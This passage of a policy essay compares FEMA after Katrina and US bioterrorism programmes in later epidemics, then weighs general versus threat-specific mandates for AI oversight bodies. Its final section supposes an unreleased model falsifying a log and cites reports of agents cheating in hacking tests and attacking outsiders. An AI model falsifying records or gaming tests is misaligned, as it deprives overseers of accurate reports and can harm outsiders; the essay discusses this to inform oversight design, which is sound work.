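By Saturday, August 27, 2005, forecasters expected Katrina to hit New Orleans as a category 4 or 5 hurricane. The city's levees could withstand roughly a category 3. Katrina made landfall on Monday. DHS had adopted a National Response Plan the previous December that put the Secretary of Homeland Security between FEMA and the president, and made the Secretary responsible for several decisions that would speed up the federal response. Secretary Chertoff, a former prosecutor and judge, told the House committee that he was not a hurricane expert.

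| Decision | When the House committee thought it was due | What Chertoff did |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an "incident of national significance" | Saturday | Declared it on Tuesday |
| Convene senior officials from the main federal agencies | Saturday or earlier | Convened them about 36 hours after landfall |
| Appoint a "principal federal official" | Saturday, from a list of trained people | Appointed Brown, who lacked the training, on Tuesday evening |
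| Invoke the plan's annex for catastrophes | Monday evening at the latest | Never invoked it |

The annex mattered most. In an ordinary disaster, the federal government waits for a state to ask for help, but the annex told agencies to send it without waiting, because a catastrophe may leave local officials unable to ask. DHS argued that the annex applied only to disasters with little or no warning. The House committee disagreed, and noted that nobody had properly exercised the annex.

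Without clear instructions, some field staff improvised. Craig Fugate, Florida's emergency director, sent water and ice to Mississippi and promised to "continue until told to stop". FEMA's coordinator in Mississippi approved the shipments and left the paperwork for later. But in Louisiana, FEMA did not answer some requests made during conference calls because it expected them in writing.

Brown's appointment as principal federal official also confused the chain of command. Chertoff called him a "battlefield commander", but under the plan he could not give orders to other federal officials. The power to direct agencies and spend money belonged to a coordinating officer in each state. DHS recognised the problem about two weeks after it chose Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard to replace Brown, and gave Allen both jobs. The Senate committee found in *Overview* that Brown had made the confusion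 worse by deliberately not communicating with Chertoff.

News of the flooding also moved slowly. On Monday evening a FEMA official, Marty Bahamonde, saw from a helicopter that about 80% of the city was under water, and he told Brown by phone at about 7 p.m. A written report from the DHS operations centre reached the White House after midnight. White House officials did not treat the levee breaches as confirmed until about 6 a.m. on Tuesday, when the centre sent another report.

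A White House adviser later said that earlier confirmation would have changed nothing. That is hard to believe, because nobody in the federal government decided to get buses until Tuesday, when a FEMA official saw the water reach the Superdome, a stadium where thousands were sheltering. Large numbers of buses arrived on Thursday. Under the timeline from the Hurricane Pam workshops, they would have been ready the previous Saturday.

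### What caused the failure

Katrina killed more than 1,500 people and devastated an area about the size of the United Kingdom, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). The House committee concluded that the problems with FEMA's staffing, training and organisation made its poor performance "all but inevitable". It also faulted state and city officials, as WUSF (2006) reported. The White House review found flaws in command, regional planning and officials' knowledge of plans. It agreed that Chertoff should have declared an incident of national significance before the storm, according to Government Executive's *White House* (2006).

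The Senate committee found that moving preparedness grants away from FEMA had weakened the agency's relationships with state and local officials. Alabama's emergency director testified that states now saw FEMA's staff only after a disaster. But the committee found no evidence that FEMA's place in DHS was itself a problem, and it thought the larger department's people and equipment could help.

GAO's *Hurricane Katrina* supplies the best argument against blaming the focus on terrorism. Auditors found that many of Katrina's lessons were similar to those of Hurricane Andrew, which struck nine years before the September 11 attacks. But FEMA had improved under Witt between the two hurricanes, so both findings could be right. The agency had partly corrected its long-standing weaknesses and then declined again.

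Poor leadership certainly contributed to the decline. Brown had spent about ten years as a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association, and almost none of his front-office staff had worked in emergency management before joining FEMA. Brown managed the response to Katrina badly, but he had correctly predicted many of the problems, and his criticism of the reorganisation was fairly accurate. Additional views in the Senate report, *Hurricane Katrina*, say Brown repeatedly warned senior White House staff that FEMA lacked the money and people for a catastrophe.

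Other failures had little to do with FEMA or terrorism. About 100,000 people in New Orleans had no means of leaving. The city promised in its plan to help them but did not say how, and the state transport department had done nothing to prepare for its part in the evacuation. The walls of two drainage canals failed at their foundations, and none of the responsible agencies had a plan for a breach. If the levees had held, FEMA's weaknesses would have led to far fewer deaths.

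The size of the disaster is also a partial defence of FEMA, though it does not excuse the missing buses, because FEMA had studied a very similar storm a year earlier. The House committee saw evidence that FEMA's response was in some respects its largest ever. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that many of the complaints about the agency were unfounded.

The Coast Guard's success after Katrina makes it harder to blame FEMA's failure on the move into DHS alone. The Coast Guard had joined the same department and put far more of its effort into port security, yet it rescued more than 33,000 people. Its crews used many of the same boats, aircraft and skills for rescue as for security. It had also kept its planning, training and response together, and the 2002 law that created DHS required the department to keep the Coast Guard's functions intact. FEMA did not get comparable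 protection until 2006.

The focus on terrorism probably explains the refused boats and much of the damage to FEMA's relationships with the states. It does not explain the failure of the canal walls or New Orleans's empty evacuation plan, and it only partly explains Chertoff's delays, since the National Response Plan covered natural disasters as well as attacks. FEMA also had two of the conditions that should make an institution easy to reuse. Most of its tasks were the same for storms and attacks, and presidential orders required DHS to prepare for all hazards. But FEMA had hundreds of vacancies and no money for team exercises, so it would have struggled with any catastrophe. This suggests that spare staff and money may matter more than a broad legal mandate when two missions compete.

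### The 2006 reform and Hurricane Sandy

The Senate committee recommended dissolving FEMA and replacing it with a new authority that would stay within DHS but handle both preparedness and response, according to Government Technology's *Hurricane Katrina Report and Recommendations Pass Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee*. Heritage Foundation's *The Senate's Katrina Report Draft* objected that when one federal agency does both jobs, all the effort goes to response and "preparedness never gets done". This is a serious objection, because planning is usually less urgent than responding to a disaster. But separating the two jobs had just produced teams and plans that did not fit together.

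Congress decided to keep and strengthen FEMA. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which President Bush signed on October 4, 2006, returned most preparedness work and grants to the agency. It required FEMA's head to have experience in emergency management and at least five years of executive leadership. It also required the head to advise the president directly during disasters. The act allowed FEMA to send help before a state asked, and barred the Secretary of Homeland Security from substantially reducing the agency's functions.

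Hurricane Sandy hit New Jersey and New York on October 29, 2012. Craig Fugate now led FEMA. In 2005, he had sent supplies to Mississippi without waiting for paperwork. President Obama declared emergencies in several states before landfall, and FEMA moved staff and supplies into the region early. DHS also sent more than a thousand employees from its other agencies, using a reserve that the 2006 act had required it to create. Many survivors waited a long time for housing aid and insurance payments, but the initial response was much faster than after Katrina.

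FEMA's response to Sandy suggests that the act worked, but Sandy was easier to handle than Katrina. New York and New Jersey had large, well-funded emergency services that kept functioning, and the storm did not leave most of a major city under water for weeks. Fugate's experience may have mattered more than the legal changes. In 1992, long before the act, FEMA had sent supplies to Kauai without waiting for a request.

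Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, was a harder test. FEMA had already sent most of the supplies in its warehouse there to victims of Hurricane Irma, and it was short of trained staff after a season of large disasters. The 2006 act had stopped DHS from taking work away from FEMA, but it could not guarantee that FEMA would have enough people to do that work.

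## Bioterrorism preparedness in natural epidemics

While FEMA was turning towards terrorism, American health agencies were preparing for attacks with smallpox and anthrax. No such mass attack has happened since, but the United States has had three large natural epidemics: H1N1 influenza in 2009, COVID-19 in 2020 and mpox in 2022. Officials used the bioterrorism programmes in all three. Legal powers and contracts generally proved more useful than stored supplies, with important exceptions.

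### What the government built

Weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Hughes and Gerberding (2002), in *Anthrax Bioterrorism*, report 22 cases and five deaths. About 10,000 people who might have inhaled the spores, including postal workers, needed advice on taking antibiotics. According to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, gave this advice slowly and confusingly.

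Congress then spent heavily. The sums below for the stockpile and Project BioShield come from *The Strategic National Stockpile* (Kuiken and Gottron, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report.

| Programme | Purpose | Money |
|---|---|---|
| State preparedness grants | Pay health departments for plans, staff, equipment and exercises | About $1.1 billion in 2002 |
| Laboratory Response Network | Links laboratories that can identify dangerous germs | Partly from the state grants |
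| Strategic National Stockpile | Stores medicines, vaccines and equipment | $52 million in 2001, $645 million in 2002 |
| Project BioShield (2004) | Buys drugs and vaccines that have no commercial market | $5.6 billion for 2004–2013 |
| Emergency use authorisation (2004) | Lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow unapproved products in an emergency | No purchasing budget |
| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, or BARDA (2006) | Pays companies to develop drugs, vaccines and tests | About $560 million in 2020, before emergency funds |

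The government already had a stockpile and a laboratory network to expand, both dating from 1999. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the CDC and the FDA, has run most of these programmes.

The early programmes concentrated on terrorism even after SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, spread to several countries in 2003. The BioShield Act, which Congress passed the next year, reserved its money for threats that the Department of Homeland Security had linked to terrorism, such as smallpox, anthrax and radiation. Sharfstein and Lurie (2023), in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, write that the focus widened in 2005, when bird flu in Asia frightened the Bush administration. That December Congress passed the PREP Act, which protects companies and health workers from most lawsuits over emergency medicines. In 2006 it created BARDA to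 deal with both natural and man-made threats.

### The smallpox campaign of 2003

Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, but in 2002 officials feared that Iraq or a terrorist group might have kept some of the virus. That December President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers, followed by as many as 10 million other emergency workers. Vaccination began in January 2003, but only about 40,000 civilians had been vaccinated by the end of the year.

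The vaccine contained a live virus that could make people seriously ill, so many hospitals and nurses refused to take part. Congress did not create a compensation fund until April. By then some vaccinated people had developed heart inflammation and others had died of heart attacks, although doctors could not establish that the vaccine had caused the deaths. American forces found no smallpox in Iraq.

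In 2004 the public health scholars Hillel Cohen, Robert Gould and Victor Sidel used this campaign to argue against bioterrorism preparedness in general. They wrote in the *American Journal of Public Health* that preparedness programs had caused illness and death, and wasted scarce public health resources, without evidence of any benefit. They also warned that more research on dangerous germs would make accidents and deliberate releases more likely. The FBI later concluded that an Army scientist had mailed the anthrax letters, which supports that warning, though he died before a court could test the evidence.

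The smallpox campaign is probably critics' best evidence that preparedness took resources from ordinary public health. Local health departments had to staff the smallpox clinics largely with nurses and managers they already employed, who then had less time for childhood vaccines or tuberculosis.

### The dual-use reply

Defenders of the spending replied that most of it was "dual-use". A laboratory that can identify anthrax can identify other germs, and an epidemiologist hired to trace a smallpox attack can also trace measles. They soon had an example in mid-2003, when 47 people in six states caught mpox, a relative of smallpox, from pet prairie dogs. State laboratories had tests for this family of viruses because of the smallpox threat, and health officials gave smallpox vaccine to about 30 people who had been near infected animals or patients.

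Sharfstein and Lurie take a position between the two sides. Both helped run the federal response to H1N1, so they are partly judging their own work. They credit the state grants with better emergency management and communications, but they describe preparedness offices with closets full of expensive computers and radios in health departments whose other divisions were losing money every year. They think that preparedness spending did not directly harm ordinary public health, but that policymakers assumed health departments already had the staff, laboratories and data systems needed to carry out the plans.

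The disagreement depends on what Congress would otherwise have done with the money. Cohen, Gould and Sidel wanted it spent on more common health problems, but Congress approved it because of the anthrax letters and might well have given ordinary clinics nothing extra. The largest cuts that Sharfstein and Lurie describe, in which tens of thousands of public health workers lost their jobs, followed the 2008 financial crisis and were not caused by bioterrorism programmes. The critics' argument about staff time is stronger, because a nurse working at a smallpox clinic was unavailable for other work that day.

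### H1N1 influenza in 2009

In April 2009 a new strain of influenza began spreading from Mexico. It led to the largest release from the stockpile until then, including 85 million N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that block most airborne particles), according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. The Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked* reports 100 million masks, which may include other types. The government also sent states about 11 million courses of antiviral drugs.

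Emergency use authorisation worked quickly. On May 1 Joshua Sharfstein, then the acting head of the FDA, allowed the general public to use the stockpiled respirators (Occupational Health & Safety, *How Many Respirators to Handle H1N1?*, 2009). The bird flu money had also paid for a government reserve of eggs in which vaccine makers could grow the virus. But the first deliveries of vaccine fell short of what HHS had led people to expect, and GAO concluded that this damaged the government's credibility.

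HHS ordered more antiviral drugs within weeks but did not substantially replace the respirators. A federally backed task force and the manufacturers' trade association had both advised it to restock.

The masks had come from special funding that Congress approved in 2007 and 2009, so replacing them would have meant using the stockpile's regular budget or asking Congress for more money. That budget was about $600 million a year, and officials said they gave priority to lifesaving drugs, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020). That choice was defensible in any one year, but over ten years it left the stockpile with very few masks.

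Earlier purchases had also reduced the money available. When BioShield pays for a new product, the stockpile's managers have to store it and replace it when it expires, often with regular funds. Kuiken and Gottron report that in December 2019 HHS expected to spend $1.04 billion on anthrax and smallpox products in 2022, but Congress provided $845 million in regular funding for the entire stockpile that year.

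### COVID-19

In October 2019 a panel of experts ranked the United States first in the world for epidemic preparedness, with 83.5 points out of 100. Within about two and a half years, COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans.

The legal powers were among the better parts of the response. The FDA authorised the first vaccine on December 11, 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic code. Full approval under the ordinary process would have taken considerably longer. The FDA could use the 2004 law because a natural virus counts as a "biological agent", even if nobody has made it into a weapon.

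BARDA's contracts let the government back several vaccines at once and pay for manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. A company would not normally stockpile a product that might fail its trials. Sharfstein and Lurie trace this purchasing authority to the 2006 act. The PREP Act removed most of the risk of lawsuits, which mattered to companies preparing to supply vaccines for hundreds of millions of healthy people. This disadvantaged people with rare but serious injuries, who usually had to apply to a federal compensation programme instead of suing.

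These powers would have achieved little without earlier research. Researchers already knew which part of the virus to target because of work on SARS, and concern about influenza had helped advance mRNA vaccines. Bioterrorism funding was only partly responsible for either advance.

The mask supply ran short almost immediately. On April 8, 2020, HHS said it was sending out all the protective equipment it had left (Biesecker 2020, *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*). Officials had estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95 respirators in a year. Replacing all 85 million used in 2009 would have helped in March 2020, but they would have covered about 2.4% of that need, or roughly nine days. Kuiken and Gottron likewise think that a restocked supply would probably have run out, because its managers had planned for a short gap in deliveries rather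 than a long national emergency.

Early testing went badly too. The FDA authorised the CDC's test on February 4, and the CDC sent it to public health laboratories, many of them members of the Laboratory Response Network. Most soon found that one component gave unreliable results. Hospitals and universities could have used their own tests instead, but once HHS had declared an emergency, the FDA expected them to obtain an emergency authorisation first. The FDA relaxed this rule only on February 29, so a law meant to speed up access to medical products slowed access to tests during the weeks when they could have helped most.

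### Where the stockpile's money went

A New York Times investigation found that nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget over the decade before 2021 went to anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions, according to *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit* (Buntz, 2021). *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*, from Becker's Hospital Review, first gives the share as more than half and later as nearly half.

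GAO found that HHS committed nearly $5 billion, excluding COVID-19 funding, to medical products for the stockpile from 2015 to 2021. About three-quarters of it was for anthrax and smallpox.

Mission lock-in is one explanation, but the New York Times investigation suggests another. It found that the financial interests of a few biotechnology companies, including Emergent, largely drove budget decisions. Emergent lobbied for purchases of an anthrax vaccine that had almost no other buyer, whereas mask makers could sell to hospitals and building sites across the country. Anthrax preparedness therefore had a determined lobby outside government.

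Buying products for an unlikely attack can be reasonable. An anthrax attack could kill thousands of people, and a city that waits until the day of the attack to order vaccine can't expect enough to arrive in time. Stockpiling masks seems less necessary because they are normally easy to buy, but in a pandemic every country wants them at the same time.

### The smallpox vaccine and mpox

Mpox spread around the world in 2022, mainly through sexual contact between men. By November 2023 the United States had recorded 31,277 cases and 55 deaths, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024). The outbreak was the fairest test of the smallpox programme short of a smallpox outbreak, because the two viruses are so closely related that a vaccine for one also protects against the other.

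The government owned two smallpox vaccines. It had enough of the older one for a national campaign, but that vaccine contains a live virus that can multiply in the body. This made it unsafe for many people with HIV, who made up a large share of mpox patients. The newer vaccine, Jynneos, contains a virus that cannot multiply in the body. BARDA had supported its development as part of the smallpox programme.

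Jynneos worked fairly well against mpox. Observational studies have put its effectiveness at 66–89% for two doses and 36–75% for one, according to *Reduced Odds of Mpox-Associated Hospitalization Among Persons Who Received JYNNEOS Vaccine*. *Extensive cryptic circulation sustains mpox among men who have sex with men*, a 2026 study, estimates 78% and 55%, with wide uncertainty. These were not randomised trials, so people who chose vaccination may have differed from those who did not.

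The stockpile had only 2,400 usable vaccine doses when the first American mpox case appeared on May 18, 2022. *Nearly 20M Doses Of Monkeypox Vaccine Reportedly Expired In US Before Outbreak* (ASCP, 2022) reports that it had held some 20 million less than a decade earlier. About 28 million doses had expired by 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review, while officials funded a longer-lasting freeze-dried version. The FDA had still not approved that version when mpox arrived. HHS told GAO that it had intended its small supply for a bioterrorist attack or for certain people at high risk, and that this contributed to the delay in distributing doses.

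Existing contracts and legal powers then made up for some of the shortage. On July 1 HHS (2022) ordered another 2.5 million doses from the manufacturer, which already held government contracts. On August 9 the FDA used emergency authorisation to allow injection into the skin instead of beneath it. This method needs 0.1 millilitres of vaccine instead of 0.5, so a vial could protect up to five people. Some clinics struggled because the stockpile did not send the special needles and syringes it requires.

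Cases peaked in early August and then fell. Vaccination cannot account for the whole decline, since many men at risk had also changed their behaviour by then and most vaccinated people had received only one dose.

### The smallpox drug and mpox

The government had also stockpiled tecovirimat, an antiviral for smallpox. The FDA approved it in 2018 without evidence from human patients, because there were none to study. In experiments on monkeys infected with mpox, 83% survived when treatment began four days after infection, and 50% survived when it began six days after. All the untreated monkeys died.

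The mpox outbreaks finally let researchers test tecovirimat properly in people, including in three large trials. Zucker, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report the results of the STOMP trial in *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox*, and ANRS (2025) covers the UNITY trial in *Large international trial UNITY reports no clinical benefit from tecovirimat*. The third trial, PALM007, took place in the Democratic Republic of Congo and studied clade I, a more severe type of the virus than the clade II involved in the 2022 outbreak.

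| Trial | Type of mpox | People randomised | Recovery with tecovirimat | Recovery with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM007 | Clade I | 597 | Median of 7 days | Median of 8 days |
| STOMP | Clade II | 412 | 83% by day 29 | 84% by day 29 |
| UNITY | Clade II | 480 | 13.4 days for active lesions | 13.4 days for active lesions |

The trials' hazard ratios compare how quickly patients recovered in the two groups, and a ratio above 1 favours the drug. The ratio was 1.13 in PALM007 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.31) and 0.98 in STOMP (0.74 to 1.31). Both intervals include 1, so neither trial showed that the drug worked, though neither ruled out a modest benefit. A fourth trial, PLATINUM-UK, was also negative, according to *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026*.

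In March 2026 the European Medicines Agency recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox but kept its approval for smallpox. Patients in the mpox trials started treatment on average six to nine days after their symptoms began, which may have been too late. *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques* found that the drug helped monkeys when treatment began on day 2 or day 5 after infection but did little when it began on day 9. After a known smallpox attack, doctors might be able to treat people before they felt ill. The stockpiled drug may still work against smallpox, the threat it was bought for, but the 2022 mpox outbreak offered few chances to use it early.

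In PALM007, 1.7% of the patients died, compared with 4.6% of reported mpox cases in the country in 2023. Everyone in the trial received supportive care, whether or not they got the smallpox antiviral. The two populations may have differed in other ways, but this ordinary care probably helped the patients more than the antiviral did.

### Did powers transfer better than supplies?

The three epidemics mostly support the idea that legal powers and contracting capacity are easier to reuse than supplies. Officials used emergency authorisation in all three, for respirators, vaccines and new ways of giving a vaccine. Legal powers are not depleted by use and need no storage. The stockpile, by contrast, ran short of masks after one epidemic, and most of its Jynneos vaccine expired before another.

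But whether supplies were general or threat-specific does not explain which ones failed. N95 respirators were among the most general items in the stockpile, and they ran out. Jynneos was bought for smallpox and worked against mpox because the viruses are closely related. Both supplies fell short because nobody had replaced enough of them.

Legal powers could also do harm when officials used them with poor judgment. The FDA delayed tests in February 2020, and the next month it used emergency authorisation to allow hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that companies had donated to the stockpile, for some COVID-19 patients. It withdrew the authorisation in June because the drug was unlikely to help. The FDA was more cautious with tecovirimat in 2022. It kept the drug's use for mpox experimental, which at first left doctors with a lot of paperwork but also made the trials easier to run.

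Contracting also had expensive failures. In 2004 HHS agreed to pay a small company, VaxGen, $877 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Vaccine Costs High, Yet Uncertainties Are Many*. FAS, a science policy group, explains that no large drug company had bid because the contract was too risky. Companies generally received BioShield money only when they delivered a product, and VaxGen never did. HHS cancelled the contract in December 2006, the same month that Congress created BARDA, which could pay companies for work before delivery. The contracting capacity that worked so well in 2020 came partly from the lessons of VaxGen's failure.

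In 2012 HHS arranged for Emergent to keep a Baltimore factory ready for a pandemic. When Emergent used it to make COVID-19 vaccines, workers contaminated one company's vaccine with an ingredient from another's, and manufacturers had to discard the equivalent of hundreds of millions of doses. BioWorld reported in May 2022 that a congressional investigation had found further problems at the plant.

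The timing of the laws also weakens the case for reuse. Of the three powers that helped most against COVID-19, only emergency authorisation came directly from the response to the anthrax letters. Congress passed the PREP Act and created BARDA after the bird flu scare, when it already had natural epidemics in mind. These later laws built on bioterrorism preparedness, but they succeeded partly because Congress had deliberately broadened the mission before the next emergency.

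Agencies with broad legal authority still fell short where they lacked staff and equipment. The 2006 act that created BARDA also required HHS to build a national network for sharing information about outbreaks in near real time. In 2022 some local officials were still entering mpox cases by hand, and GAO found in 2024 that the network did not yet exist.

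## General or threat-specific mandates for AI oversight bodies

Governments can make an AI oversight body responsible for all serious AI risks, or only for named threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A third option is a general body with a misalignment unit whose staff and budget cannot be moved to other work. Congress faced a similar choice about scope when planning for biological threats, and it passed two of the laws that helped most against COVID-19 after widening its plans from bioterrorism to natural epidemics.

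One way to compare these designs is by the response each would require to a worrying finding. Suppose a developer discovers that an unreleased model falsified a log during an internal test. Nobody was hurt, and no user or hacker told the model to do it. Few of the designs now under discussion would require anyone outside the company to respond.

### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) asks how an employer should reward someone whose tasks are not all equally easy to measure. One example is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which standardised tests do not measure. Rewarding one task encourages hard work but also draws attention away from other tasks that need the same person's time.

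Suppose a testing institute has 100 staff days to divide between misuse tests and misalignment tests. The public value of each kind of test is 10 times the square root of the days spent on it, because staff find the most obvious problems in the first few days. The best split is 50 days each. But ministers can easily count the weapons-related weaknesses that staff find, and have trouble grading a study of deception, so they give more credit for misuse work. Staff who want as much credit as possible will then divide their days in proportion to the square of the credit given for each kind of work.

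| Credit for misuse work compared with misalignment work | Days on misuse | Days on misalignment | Total public value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 141 |
| Double | 80 | 20 | 134 |
| Triple | 90 | 10 | 126 |

Stronger rewards might also make the team work longer, which the table leaves out. To make up for the lost value, staff would have to work about 11 extra days, split the same way, with double credit for misuse work, and 25 with triple credit.

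The distortion can be even greater in Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, where workers care about their total effort but not how they divide it between tasks. Slightly better pay for one task then attracts all their effort. If the employer also needs the other task done, a fixed wage can be better than any bonus.

Rewarding misalignment work as strongly as misuse work would be difficult, because rewards depend largely on luck when performance is measured poorly. An institute that finds no deception might have tested honest models, or it might have used bad tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another, with weaker rewards. They also find that each task should be one worker's responsibility. For an AI institute, this would mean judging the misuse team by its findings and giving the misalignment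 team a steady budget.

### Agencies with too many goals

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies this reasoning to American federal agencies. He argues that an agency tends to neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if officials want what Congress wants and no industry has captured them.

Biber's main example is the US Forest Service. In 1960 Congress told it to manage the national forests for recreation, wildlife and water as well as timber. The service was slow to collect information about the goals other than timber, and it didn't give them much more weight until the later 1980s and 1990s, partly because it had by then hired people from a wider range of professions. Congress was also partly to blame for the delay, because it kept asking for more timber sales.

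Testing for misuse and testing for misalignment conflict less than cutting timber and protecting wildlife do. Britain's AISI found agents cheating in its hacking tests, so the same test logs can be used to study both. But staff cannot spend the same month looking for hidden aims in a model and running a weapons test. If Biber is right, an institute with a general mandate would probably keep noticing misalignment that turns up in its misuse tests but neglect slower misalignment studies that need their own staff.

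Biber considers several remedies, all with drawbacks.

| Remedy | American example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators take the decision back | Since 1964, only Congress can create wilderness areas | It uses up legislators' time |
| Split the agency | In 1974 Congress separated nuclear safety from nuclear research and development | Some tasks are too closely connected to separate |
| Change the agency's culture | Since 1970, agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects | Staff may resist |
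| Let another agency comment | Wildlife officials advise on licences for hydroelectric dams | The deciding agency can ignore weak advice |
| Let another agency block decisions | The Fish and Wildlife Service reviews federal projects that could wipe out a species | Lawsuits and delay |

AISI and the US testing centre at NIST can only comment on new models. A veto would make either body's findings hard to ignore, but it would also give developers a strong reason to challenge every test in court.

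### The case for a narrow mandate

A body with a short list of threats can hire specialists in each, and legislators can ask every year what it did about each one. Too many responsibilities may also hurt performance. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) examined a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those balancing more programmes performed worse. The main reason seemed to be that these agencies often had to both support and restrain the same people or companies. Their staff were also less sure how their work related to the agency's goals.

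This evidence is a stronger argument against the NIST centre's current role than against a broad safety mandate. The centre is supposed to be the AI industry's main contact in the federal government, help American companies lead the world, and find faults in their models. A body that tested the same models for both misuse and misalignment would be checking the companies both times, so it would not have to take conflicting positions towards them.

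A narrow mandate may also help a body survive. Politicians of most parties want to stop terrorists from making weapons, whereas a mandate covering "all serious AI risks" can sound like permission to regulate everything. The NIST centre survived a change of administration with a mission focused on national security. But a body's survival is less valuable for misalignment work if its mission excludes misalignment.

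### The case for a broad mandate

A mandate that lists specific threats can only cover those its drafters thought of or considered urgent. A broad mandate lets staff investigate a new threat without waiting for legislation, and it reduces the risk that several bodies will each leave a case to the others.

Governments often respond to a disaster by splitting up an agency's responsibilities. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in 2010, the US government broke up the agency that had both leased offshore oil fields and policed them. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to test the thinking behind such reforms. In the model, competing missions make an agency's priorities less clear and its performance worse, but one broad agency can still do better than several if the work needs coordination. The model doesn't show how often this is true in practice.

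Separate misuse and misalignment bodies would need the same logs from the start of an AI incident, because it is often unclear at first whether a person directed the agent. They would also need many of the same specialists, who are scarce.

A broad mandate does not guarantee attention either, since FEMA had one after 2001 but lacked the staff and money to carry it out.

### A protected unit inside a general body

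Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice about separating jobs supports creating a protected misalignment unit within a large general institute. The institute could give the unit its own budget and not judge it by how many dangerous models it finds. But *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that separating missions inside an organisation, or ranking some above others, can lead to poor coordination and neglected goals.

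The misalignment unit's staff and budget should therefore be protected, but information should still be shared between the unit and the rest of the oversight body. AISI's best early evidence of agents attacking outsiders came from a test of hacking ability, and a misalignment unit without access to that test's logs would have missed it. The unit's head should also be able to take findings directly to a minister, because a director with other priorities might not pass them on.

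This is probably the best of the three designs for misalignment, if the institute is large enough. In a centre with a $15 million budget, a protected unit might have only a handful of people, too few to study a large incident. But at least someone there would be responsible for investigating the falsified log, if the developer chose to share it.

### The EU's list of risks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines a list with a broader duty. Companies that sign it must assess four specified risks for each of their most advanced models:

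- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories to the Code must look for other risks that could affect society on a large scale. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It lists misalignment and deception among the possible causes, so signatories must consider misalignment themselves.

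The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each signatory must also assign four roles for managing these risks: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance. Signatories must give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. This arrangement is similar to a protected unit, but it is inside the company.

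A signatory that found the falsified log would have to consider it when assessing the risk of loss of control. It would also have to send the AI Office an updated report on the model if the finding seriously undermined its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. But the signatory makes that judgment itself, and the first report on a model is due only when the model goes on the market, so the AI Office might never hear about a falsified log from a research model.

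### Putting the NIST centre into law

On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would write the NIST centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule on how much a bill can authorise.

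The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is mostly about misuse and security. The director's first duty is to improve security and reduce the risk of misuse. The seven threats listed under that duty include jailbreaks, tampering with models, and theft of a model by copying it, but none is a model acting on its own. The director may also assess any "flaw" that results from AI systems and take any other action needed to measure AI risks. The director could therefore study misalignment, but could also choose to work only on the listed threats.

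The bill's measures of success favour the items on the list. The Commerce Secretary would have to send Congress a yearly report on the centre's goals and metrics, and a comparison of American and foreign AI. The law would also expire after five years, so the centre would need results to show Congress. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that misalignment work would suffer unless somebody developed a good way to measure it.

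If the centre learned of the falsified log, its director could report it directly to the National Security Council. That direct access would be useful, since the White House largely ignored the centre in June, but the bill would give the director no power to make or enforce rules.

The confidentiality clause might even make a response harder. The centre could not publish a developer's information without its consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This would give developers more reason to share the log, but California, for example, could not use it as grounds for restricting the company's tests unless it got the same evidence another way. In aviation, by contrast, pilots who report mistakes to NASA get some protection from penalties, but the FAA can still change the rules for everyone.

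The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the centre out of NIST. According to Transformer, some legislators have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But when Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, it gave safety to a separate regulator, and the department grew out of the half that developed nuclear technology. The centre might face less pressure there to promote AI companies, but more pressure to concentrate on weapons.

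### Licensed auditors

Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a much broader proposal in early June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. This discussion draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, the centre would get $100 million a year for three years and could charge fees. It would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, and every large developer would have to hire one.

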